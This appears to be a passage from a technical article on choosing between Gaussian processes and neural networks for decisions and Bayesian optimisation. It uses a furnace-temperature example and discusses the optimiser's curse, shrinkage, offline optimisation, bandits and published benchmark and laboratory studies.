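In an example with ten options, the true values come from a normal distribution with mean m₀ = 0 and variance 1, and each raw estimate adds independent normal error with variance 1. The highest raw estimate averages 2.18, but the true value of that option averages 1.09. Shrinking the estimates toward m₀ halves each one here, so the highest then averages 1.09 as well.

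Here the errors are equally large, so shrinkage doesn't change which option ranks first, but it can when the errors differ in size. Suppose one setting has an estimate of 1.2 with an error variance of 0.1, and another has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 3. After shrinkage the estimates are 1.09 and 0.50, so the engineer should choose the first setting.

A GP's mean already includes this kind of shrinkage. If the kernel, prior mean and noise variance are correct, the GP's prediction for the setting it ranks best is correct on average, with no further adjustment for having picked the maximum. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for website experiments and confirms it in simulations. When the prior matched the process that generated the true effects, shrunken estimates were unbiased even among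 statistically significant experiments.

The guarantee no longer holds when the prior is wrong. In the same simulations, shrinkage towards zero did worse as the average true effect moved away from zero. When a few true effects were much larger than a normal distribution would allow, it was less accurate than no correction. The zero-mean GP has the same problem if the furnace's profit does follow the line.

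Mudd and colleagues suggest shrinking extreme estimates less than the usual formula does. With v and σ² both equal to 1 and a prior mean of zero, their method reduces an estimate of 2 to about 1.1 and an estimate of 10 to about 9.6, whereas the usual formula cuts the 10 to 5. They tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new users. The average error against the repeat was 1.28 thousandths for the raw estimates, 1.12 with the usual shrinkage and 1.01 with the new method.

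This works because an extreme measured effect is evidence that the true effect is large. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the network's prediction of 9 at 250 °C, which is extreme only because the network extends a line far beyond the measured temperatures.

Where data are sparse, regularisation can itself make the predicted gain exceed the real one. Bastani and colleagues show this with an example in which an agency assigns refugees to city A or city B. Each person's outcome depends on a characteristic x, not on the city, but nearly everyone in the records went to B. It is therefore impossible to tell from the records whether x matters everywhere or only in B. Because of its weight decay, ridge regression splits the effect evenly between these two explanations, and so predicts that people with low values of x would do better in A. The predicted gain is about 0.2 times the true effect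 of x, although no assignment can improve outcomes.

Checking the recommendation with a second model fitted to fresh data does not help, because the second model has the same bias. For example, a second network that extrapolates in a straight line, trained on new runs at 150 and 170 °C, would give much the same prediction at 250 °C as the first.

Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published in *Management Science* over ten years that fitted a model, used it to choose a policy and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 judged the policy with the same kind of model they had used to choose it, and 35 used the same fitted model. In a simulation of refugee placement with 43 locations, such methods produced estimated gains of around 60 percent, even though no assignment could raise employment.

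### When the next run is the last

If the engineer has to commit to a temperature without more trials, caution seems the natural choice. Buckman and colleagues favor it, arguing that most real problems have many bad options, few good ones and too little data to be sure about most of them. Some bad option will then have an overly favorable estimate, and lowering the estimates for uncertain options keeps it from being chosen.

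*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies a simpler problem, with a finite list of options and a fixed number of past trials for each. It compares rules that choose the option with the highest average result, the highest lower bound or the highest upper bound. With suitable margins, all three rules have nearly the best possible worst-case loss. None of them is best in every case, and a rule that does as well as possible in one situation must do far worse than necessary in another.

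In Xiao and colleagues' analysis, the cautious rule does well if at least one good option has had many trials. The exploratory rule does well under a much stronger condition, that all the bad options have had many trials. When they picked the well-tried options at random from a list of ten, the cautious rule had the smaller guaranteed loss at least 90 percent of the time. With only two options, neither rule had an advantage.

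Whether to follow the cautious rule for the furnace depends on whether 170 °C is already a good setting. An engineer who chose the first two temperatures from long experience can reasonably stay close to them. But if they were just the lowest settings on the dial, following the rule may keep the furnace at a poor setting.

### When both models give the same advice

For many decisions, the choice of model makes no difference. If the engineer can only run the furnace between 150 and 170 °C, the GP and the network both lead to a choice of 170 °C. They lead to the same choice for any upper limit up to 181 °C, because both predictions are still rising there. The predictions for 250 °C differ by as much as 9 units, but this doesn't affect the decision if 250 °C is not an option.

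The choice can be easy even when a setting is far from the data. If the customer offered a rent of 10, both models' predictions would favor accepting it, since neither predicts a profit above 9 anywhere in the range.

The choice of model matters when a setting lies well outside the range of the trials, one model predicts that it will beat the best alternative while the other predicts that it won't, and a mistake would be serious. An engineer can check this in a few minutes by listing the realistic settings and seeing which one each model ranks first. If both models rank the same setting first, time spent choosing between them is probably wasted, although both could be wrong.

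### When caution is costly

If the linear trend is real, the GP's highest-mean choice earns 2.09 when 9 was available, so the engineer gives up 6.91 on every run. That may be acceptable for a single run, to avoid a possible loss of 11, but not over a season of runs.

The calculation is very different if a bad trial wastes only one day. Suppose the engineer has ten runs left and can return to a better setting after any of them.

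| Plan for ten runs | Total if the line is true | Total if the hump is true |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 181 °C | 20.9 | 12.5 |
| Start at 250 °C, go back to 180 °C if it fails | 90 | 0.25 |
| Start at 180 °C, then choose | 83 | 12.5 |

Over repeated runs, going straight to 250 °C beats staying at 181 °C if the line has more than a 15 percent chance of being right. For a single run, the threshold is 64 percent. The lower threshold assumes that a failed run does no lasting harm. If a failure could wreck the furnace, the 64 percent threshold applies.

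The last plan does better still. At 180 °C the line predicts a profit of 2 and the hump predicts 1.25. Repeated runs scatter by only 0.1, so one run will almost certainly show which curve is right. This plan is never worse than staying put, and it beats the jump to 250 °C unless the probability that the line is right exceeds 64 percent. It works this well because there are only two candidate curves. With more, the engineer might have to extend the range gradually, as described earlier.

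Rules for repeated trials account for some of this. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) calls the highest-mean rule "too greedy too soon" because it tends to settle on the first decent setting it finds. The paper studies the exploratory rule with a multiplier that grows slowly with each trial, and proves that the rule's average loss per trial shrinks towards zero for common kernels. For 51 possible temperatures and a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, the paper's formula starts with a multiplier of about 3.7 instead of 2, which would move the GP's first choice from 192 to 198 °C.

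Expected improvement is the best rule when one trial remains and the engineer's final choice must be a setting that has been tested. Frazier notes that it is not guaranteed to be best when more trials remain, and that the best plan for several trials is usually too hard to compute.

All of these rules still depend on the model's assumptions. After a profit of 2 at 180 °C, a GP that keeps its 20-degree length-scale and zero prior mean would still predict a return to zero by 250 °C. Rules using this GP would raise the temperature only a little at a time, so if the trend is real, most of the ten days could pass before they reached the best settings.

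## Experiments in which the models chose what to try

An engineer with ten furnace runs left could use Bayesian optimisation to choose each one. The method fits a model to the trials so far and picks the next setting using an acquisition rule such as expected improvement. The engineer runs that trial, adds the result to the table and repeats the process. Researchers can compare models by giving each one the same starting trials and budget, then comparing the best outcomes found. Accurate predictions at poor settings have little effect on this comparison.

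### A standard GP against six network models

In 2023 Li and colleagues compared six network models with a GP that used a Matérn kernel. Two were Bayesian networks whose weights were sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one using all the rows at every step and the other using small random batches. The other four were an ensemble of five networks, a linearised Laplace approximation, an infinitely wide Bayesian network and deep kernel learning. All the models used expected improvement to choose the next point to try. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten repetitions.

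| Problem | Inputs | Starting trials | New trials per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann (artificial) | 6 | 10 | 10 | GP slightly ahead of full Monte Carlo |
| Ackley (artificial) | 10 | 10 | 10 | Full Monte Carlo ahead of GP |
| Landing a simulated spacecraft | 12 | 50 | 50 | GP best |
| Pest control | 25 | 20 | 4 | Infinitely wide network best |
| Mobile phone coverage | 30 | 10 | 5 | GP best |
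| Training a small network to copy a large one | over 6,000 | 100 | 10 | Infinitely wide network best |

No model was best overall. The GP was competitive on the standard problems, and full Monte Carlo was usually the best of the finite Bayesian networks. The ensemble did surprisingly badly, and on several problems it stopped improving at a lower outcome than the other models reached. Changing the number of networks in the ensemble made little difference, but more data helped. It did much better on a problem with 200 inputs and 2,000 starting trials.

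This fits the earlier finding that networks trained on few rows tend to resemble one another. When their predictions for an untried setting are similar, its error bar is narrow, and its expected improvement is low unless the predicted outcome is already high.

The infinitely wide network had its clearest advantage on problems with many inputs. In some of these, the function to maximise was itself a neural network with random weights, which favoured the infinitely wide network. But it also did best on random polynomials and on the copying task, so the choice of functions can't fully explain its advantage.

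### Means or error bars

To find out what made the difference, Li and colleagues built hybrid models that took the mean from one model and the error bar from another. On problems with few inputs, the GP did best with its own mean and error bar, and replacing either one in full Monte Carlo helped little. With more inputs, the best model combined the mean from full Monte Carlo with the GP's error bar. A hybrid with the infinitely wide network's mean and the GP's error bar also beat the plain GP on a varied set of problems. On the copying task, the infinitely wide network had both the better mean and the better error bar.

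So the networks' advantage with many inputs came mostly from their mean predictions. The GP's prior also described these functions poorly. On the artificial Ackley function, the GP had the higher marginal likelihood with 10 or 20 inputs, but the infinitely wide network did with 50 or 100. On a random-network function with 800 inputs, the log marginal likelihood of 1,000 random points was about −63,000 for the GP and −2,900 for the infinitely wide network. Here, at least, the model whose prior suited the function better also made better choices.

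### What a longer length-scale changed

The GP's poor mean predictions probably came from a length-scale that was too short for the number of inputs, as described earlier. Li and colleagues scaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and gave the GP a prior on the length-scale with an average of 0.5. With 100 inputs, two random points are typically about eight of those length-scales apart, so the GP's mean prediction is flat almost everywhere and can't guide the search.

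Fitting the length-scale to the data doesn't reliably solve this. If every pair of trials is already almost uncorrelated, the gradient of the marginal likelihood with respect to the length-scale is close to zero, so the software leaves the length-scale near its starting value. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, conclude that these vanishing gradients play a major role in the failures of GPs with many inputs. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends a better starting value and no prior on the length-scale.

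*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) instead changed the prior so that its typical length-scale grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With this change, an ordinary GP clearly outperformed more elaborate methods on several practical problems.

*BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) then compared this GP with the infinitely wide network on six problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs, including designing a car and controlling simulated robots. Each method started with 30 trials and chose 1,000 more, and the researchers repeated each search 20 times. The GP did at least as well as the network, and sometimes considerably better. Li and colleagues had used an older GP because their study predated the new prior.

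A single default setting explains this reversal of one of the main findings of 2023. Doumont and colleagues also put the new prior into TuRBO, an older GP method that searches only in a region around the best trial so far, and it generally improved. But restricting the search in this way added nothing once the GP had the new prior and a version of expected improvement that is easier to maximise. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from tuning.

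They see no compelling evidence that any more complex model beats a well-implemented GP when there are many continuous inputs. But that conclusion depends on the choice of problems. On each of three artificial functions from earlier papers, a different method did best by a wide margin.

A GP can do well in this setting by predicting a straight line. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses a modified linear kernel, so predictions are linear in the inputs the kernel receives, and finds that it performs about as well as the most sophisticated methods. With hundreds of inputs and about a thousand trials, there may be too little data to learn much more than whether each input raises or lowers the outcome. Each input is also restricted to a fixed range, which limits how far a wrong line can lead the search.

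### Pretrained networks as guides

*GIT-BO* (Yu, Picard and Ahmed, 2025) uses the second version of TabPFN to guide searches with up to 500 inputs. At each step, TabPFN predicts the outcomes at a large set of candidate settings. GIT-BO then calculates how the predicted mean changes with each input and finds the ten directions in which it changes most. It searches for the next trial only along these directions, using the exploratory rule with a multiplier of 2.33.

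GIT-BO had the best average rank among six methods, 1.92, over 60 versions of 20 problems, with 200 starting trials and 500 chosen ones. It did best on the engineering problems, but BAxUS, a GP method, was better on the artificial functions. GIT-BO failed on two of the 20 problems, a path-planning task for a rover and the artificial Styblinski–Tang function.

Much of the gain came from narrowing the search. TabPFN did worse when it had to search all 500 inputs at once, and other ways of restricting the search also helped it. The ten directions worked with a GP too, so they don't depend on a pretrained network. Doumont and colleagues add that the comparison used a version of Hvarfner's GP that differs from the original, and that such reimplementations can perform noticeably worse. The result shows that TabPFN can guide a large search, but is weak evidence that TabPFN does so better than a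 good GP.

Laboratory tables are usually much smaller. *Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models for Bayesian Optimization in Materials Discovery* (2026) replays 15 finished campaigns, each with three to six inputs and 66 to 1,386 recorded trials. A model starts with two random trials from the record, then repeatedly chooses another and receives its recorded outcome. The study compares TabPFN-3 and TabICL with GPs using seven kernels and with two tree methods, each under five acquisition rules.

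TabPFN ranked first on both collections of campaigns. The researchers picked the best version of each kind of model after seeing the results, which makes all of them look better than they would in practice. This probably helped the GP more, because they chose the best GP from 35 combinations of kernel and rule but the best TabPFN from only five. The selected TabPFN beat the selected GP in most campaigns and lost at most once.

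The GP's problem was the choice of kernel. One kernel, derived from a neural network, was the best on two campaigns and the worst on another. In two of the five campaigns in one collection, the best and worst kernels differed by about as much as a GP and random choice did. A user with two trials can't tell which kernel is right, so a pretrained network that needs no kernel has an advantage. TabPFN's error bars probably helped too, since its top two versions on each collection used rules that take uncertainty into account.

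Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN. The models could choose only from settings that somebody had already tried, and most of the campaigns in one collection had used Bayesian optimisation. A live search could reach settings far outside the record, like the engineer's 210 °C, where these results offer little guidance.

A search needs a model that ranks the candidates correctly, which isn't quite the same as predicting their values accurately. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) measures both on 29 artificial functions. A GP beat TabPFN on prediction error on 14 functions, lost on 14 and tied on one. Its predicted order was closer to the true order than TabPFN's on 12 functions and further from it on 17. Two models can therefore be about equally accurate while one is slightly more useful for choosing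 what to try.

Ordinary networks have also clearly succeeded on inputs that came from other networks. *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, covers 61 tasks on proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. The inputs are long lists of features that large pretrained networks compute for each molecule. Ensembles and networks with a Bayesian last layer consistently outperformed GPs when they used Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible function at random and tries the setting where that function is highest. With an ensemble, the user can pick one member at random and try the setting where its prediction is highest.

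The good result for ensembles may not contradict Li and colleagues, because the two studies used different rules for choosing candidates as well as different inputs. Expected improvement needs error bars of about the right width, while Thompson sampling can work with poor ones as long as the predicted best candidate differs between ensemble members.

### Optimisation from a fixed dataset

In offline optimisation, the user has a fixed table of past designs and can't run new trials during the search, so the model chooses only once. A common method fits a network to the table and then improves a design by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the inputs a little in the direction that raises the prediction most. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) warns that this search can move into regions beyond the data, where the network's predictions are very uncertain. The highest prediction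 found is then often an overestimate.

This is the optimiser's curse again, and it gets worse with more inputs. Suppose the outcome doesn't depend on any of d inputs, but the network's slope for each one has an independent error with standard deviation s. The slope in the steepest direction is then about s√d. A search that moves a distance r from the data in that direction finds a predicted gain of about rs√d, although the true gain is zero. With 100 inputs, the false gain is about five times as large as with four.

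Conservative training tries to prevent this by adding a penalty to the network's training error:

α × (average prediction at the designs the search finds − average prediction at the designs in the table)

Training then lowers the network's predictions for the designs where the search ends. The search runs again as the network changes, and may find new designs to penalise.

The furnace shows how much this depends on the network's shape. Take a straight line with slope w through 160 °C, and a search that runs to the limit of 250 °C, which is 4.5 steps away. The average prediction at the two trials is zero, so training minimises

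2(1 − w/2)² + 4.5αw

The minimum is at w = 2 − 4.5α. With α = 0.2, the slope falls from 2 to 1.1. The line now fits the trials badly, but the search still goes to 250 °C because the line rises.

If a network has a kink at 170 °C, training can lower its predictions above that temperature with almost no effect on the fit, so it can keep lowering them until the search no longer goes past 170 °C. The engineer then stays at the best setting tried so far. This avoids the loss of 11 if profit follows the hump, but gives up a profit of 9 if it follows the line.

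The zero-mean GP has a similar safeguard, because gradient ascent from 170 °C stops at the peak of its mean, at 181 °C. The GP with an added linear kernel has no such peak, so whether a GP is safe to search in this way depends on its prior mean and kernel. The penalty strength α is no easier to set than a length-scale, because the table contains no outcomes in the region where the penalty matters.

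Another approach is to train a generative model to propose designs for a desired outcome. This avoids searching for designs that maximize the network's predictions, but if the user asks for an outcome better than any in the table, the generative model also has to extrapolate.

### Control learned from few trials

In learned control, the model's predictions determine a long series of actions. A dynamics model predicts a machine's next state from its current state and the action taken. PILCO, an early method for learning control from little data, uses a GP for this, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) builds its model the same way. The GP has a zero prior mean and a squared-exponential kernel, and predicts the change in state from one step to the next.

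When a GP is trained to predict the change in state, its predicted change far from the data is zero, so it predicts that the machine will stay where it is. This is reasonable for a cart at rest but wrong for one rolling at a steady speed. A ReLU network would continue the trend in the changes, which may suit the rolling cart better, but small errors can grow very quickly over a long forecast. If the network wrongly predicts that the state grows by 10 percent at each step, the predicted state after 50 steps is about 117 times too large.

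People often choose between the models based on the number of rows. The computation needed to fit an exact GP grows with the cube of that number. Ten trials of 25 steps give 250 rows, while 100 trials of 1,000 steps give 100,000, which is 400 times as many rows and requires 64 million times as much computation. A GP suits the smaller table, but an ensemble of networks can handle the larger one much more easily.

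GPs are also easier to analyse. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) uses them for its theory partly because they have exact formulas for the mean and the epistemic uncertainty. But being easier to compute or analyse doesn't show that GPs lead to better control than ensembles.

### Contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit, the situation changes before each choice. For example, a clinic sees a new patient, chooses one of several treatments and learns only how that treatment worked. If the model underestimates a treatment, the clinic may never try it enough to correct the estimate.

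Li and colleagues cite work from 2020 to 2022 that used the neural tangent kernel to guide exploration in this setting. One such rule adds a bonus to the trained network's prediction:

bonus = γ √(g(x)ᵀ Z⁻¹ g(x))

Here g(x) is the vector of derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights, as in the linearised Laplace approximation. Z is a multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ over past choices, and γ sets how much to explore. The bonus is large when the network's derivatives for the current patient and treatment differ from those for past patients and treatments.

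The rule therefore combines a network's mean with the kind of error bar a GP would give. In Li and colleagues' hybrid tests, a similar combination did best on problems with many inputs. Li and colleagues also report that ensembles did badly in one of these earlier papers because the ensembles explored too little, which agrees with their own results.

### Enzymes and cell extracts

Two research teams recently compared GPs with networks before starting their laboratory campaigns, and they chose different models. In *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) wanted an enzyme that makes one particular form of a chemical product. They varied five positions in the enzyme, each of which can hold any of 20 amino acids, so there were 3.2 million possible variants.

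To choose a model, they first simulated the search on two other proteins for which nearly all of the 160,000 variants had already been measured. Each simulation started with 96 random variants and added four rounds of 96. Ensembles of networks and ensembles of trees gave the most consistent results across different ways of encoding a protein as numbers. The GP couldn't use the longest encoding, which had 1,280 numbers for each position. Longer length-scales, which had solved this problem elsewhere, did not solve it here.

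In the laboratory, the team first tested 216 random variants. An ensemble of five networks then chose two more rounds of 90 variants each by Thompson sampling. Nearly a third of the first 90 were better than the best random variant. By the end, the yield of the desired product had risen from 12 to 93 percent.

In the simulations, models that predicted better did not always choose better variants. With the longest protein description, deep kernel learning found the best variants despite having the largest errors and the worst-calibrated error bars. Yang and colleagues measured errors and calibration over all the variants. Most variants of a protein work poorly, and a model can be wrong about thousands of those and still find a good one.

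Wagner, Hoang and colleagues (2026) chose a GP instead in *Active-learning-guided optimization of cell-free systems for genome-wide transcriptomic profiling*. They wanted to make a bacterial cell extract produce more messenger RNA by changing the mixture of salts, nucleotides and other ingredients added to it. There were about 1.7 million possible mixtures at first. They compared a GP, a small neural network and two tree methods by repeatedly training on 80 percent of their data and predicting the other 20 percent. The GP was consistently the most accurate.

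The campaign began with 100 mixtures, ran for ten more rounds and tested 653 mixtures in total. The best one produced about 20 times as much RNA as the standard mixture according to a fluorescent marker, and 7.5 times as much when the RNA was purified and measured directly. The researchers think the true figure lies between the two.

Widening the search range helped far more than testing uncertain mixtures. In one round, the researchers chose half the mixtures by expected improvement and half by a rule that favoured those with uncertain predictions, and the uncertain ones led to no further improvement. After six rounds, the best mixture was no more than four times as good as the standard one, and the 50 best mixtures tended to contain the highest permitted concentration of nucleotides. The researchers then raised the limits for nucleotides and magnesium, and the next round brought a large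 improvement. The GP could not have chosen those mixtures earlier because they were outside the permitted range.

The two teams' choices are consistent with the other evidence. The GP did well with eight continuous ingredients, and the networks did well with long descriptions of proteins. But neither team ran laboratory trials selected using the model it had rejected, so we don't know how much the choice of model contributed to the final result.

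Gaussian processes (GPs) and neural networks have both guided searches in the same laboratory. *Self-driving laboratory platform for many-objective self-optimisation of polymer nanoparticle synthesis* used one method that applies Thompson sampling to GPs and another that combines a radial basis function network with an evolutionary search. The methods differ in both model and search strategy, so either could explain a difference in their results.

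*Active learning sequential surrogate-based optimization (AL-SSBO) versus response surface methodology* (2026) has a better design for separating the two. In its study of making a food fat from sunflower oil, three models, including a GP and a random forest, started from the same trials and used the same search method. Each model chose two reaction conditions in each of five rounds and learned only from the results of its own choices. With three repeats of every condition, this takes 30 reactions per model. A laboratory could therefore compare a GP with a network using 60 reactions beyond the shared starting trials.
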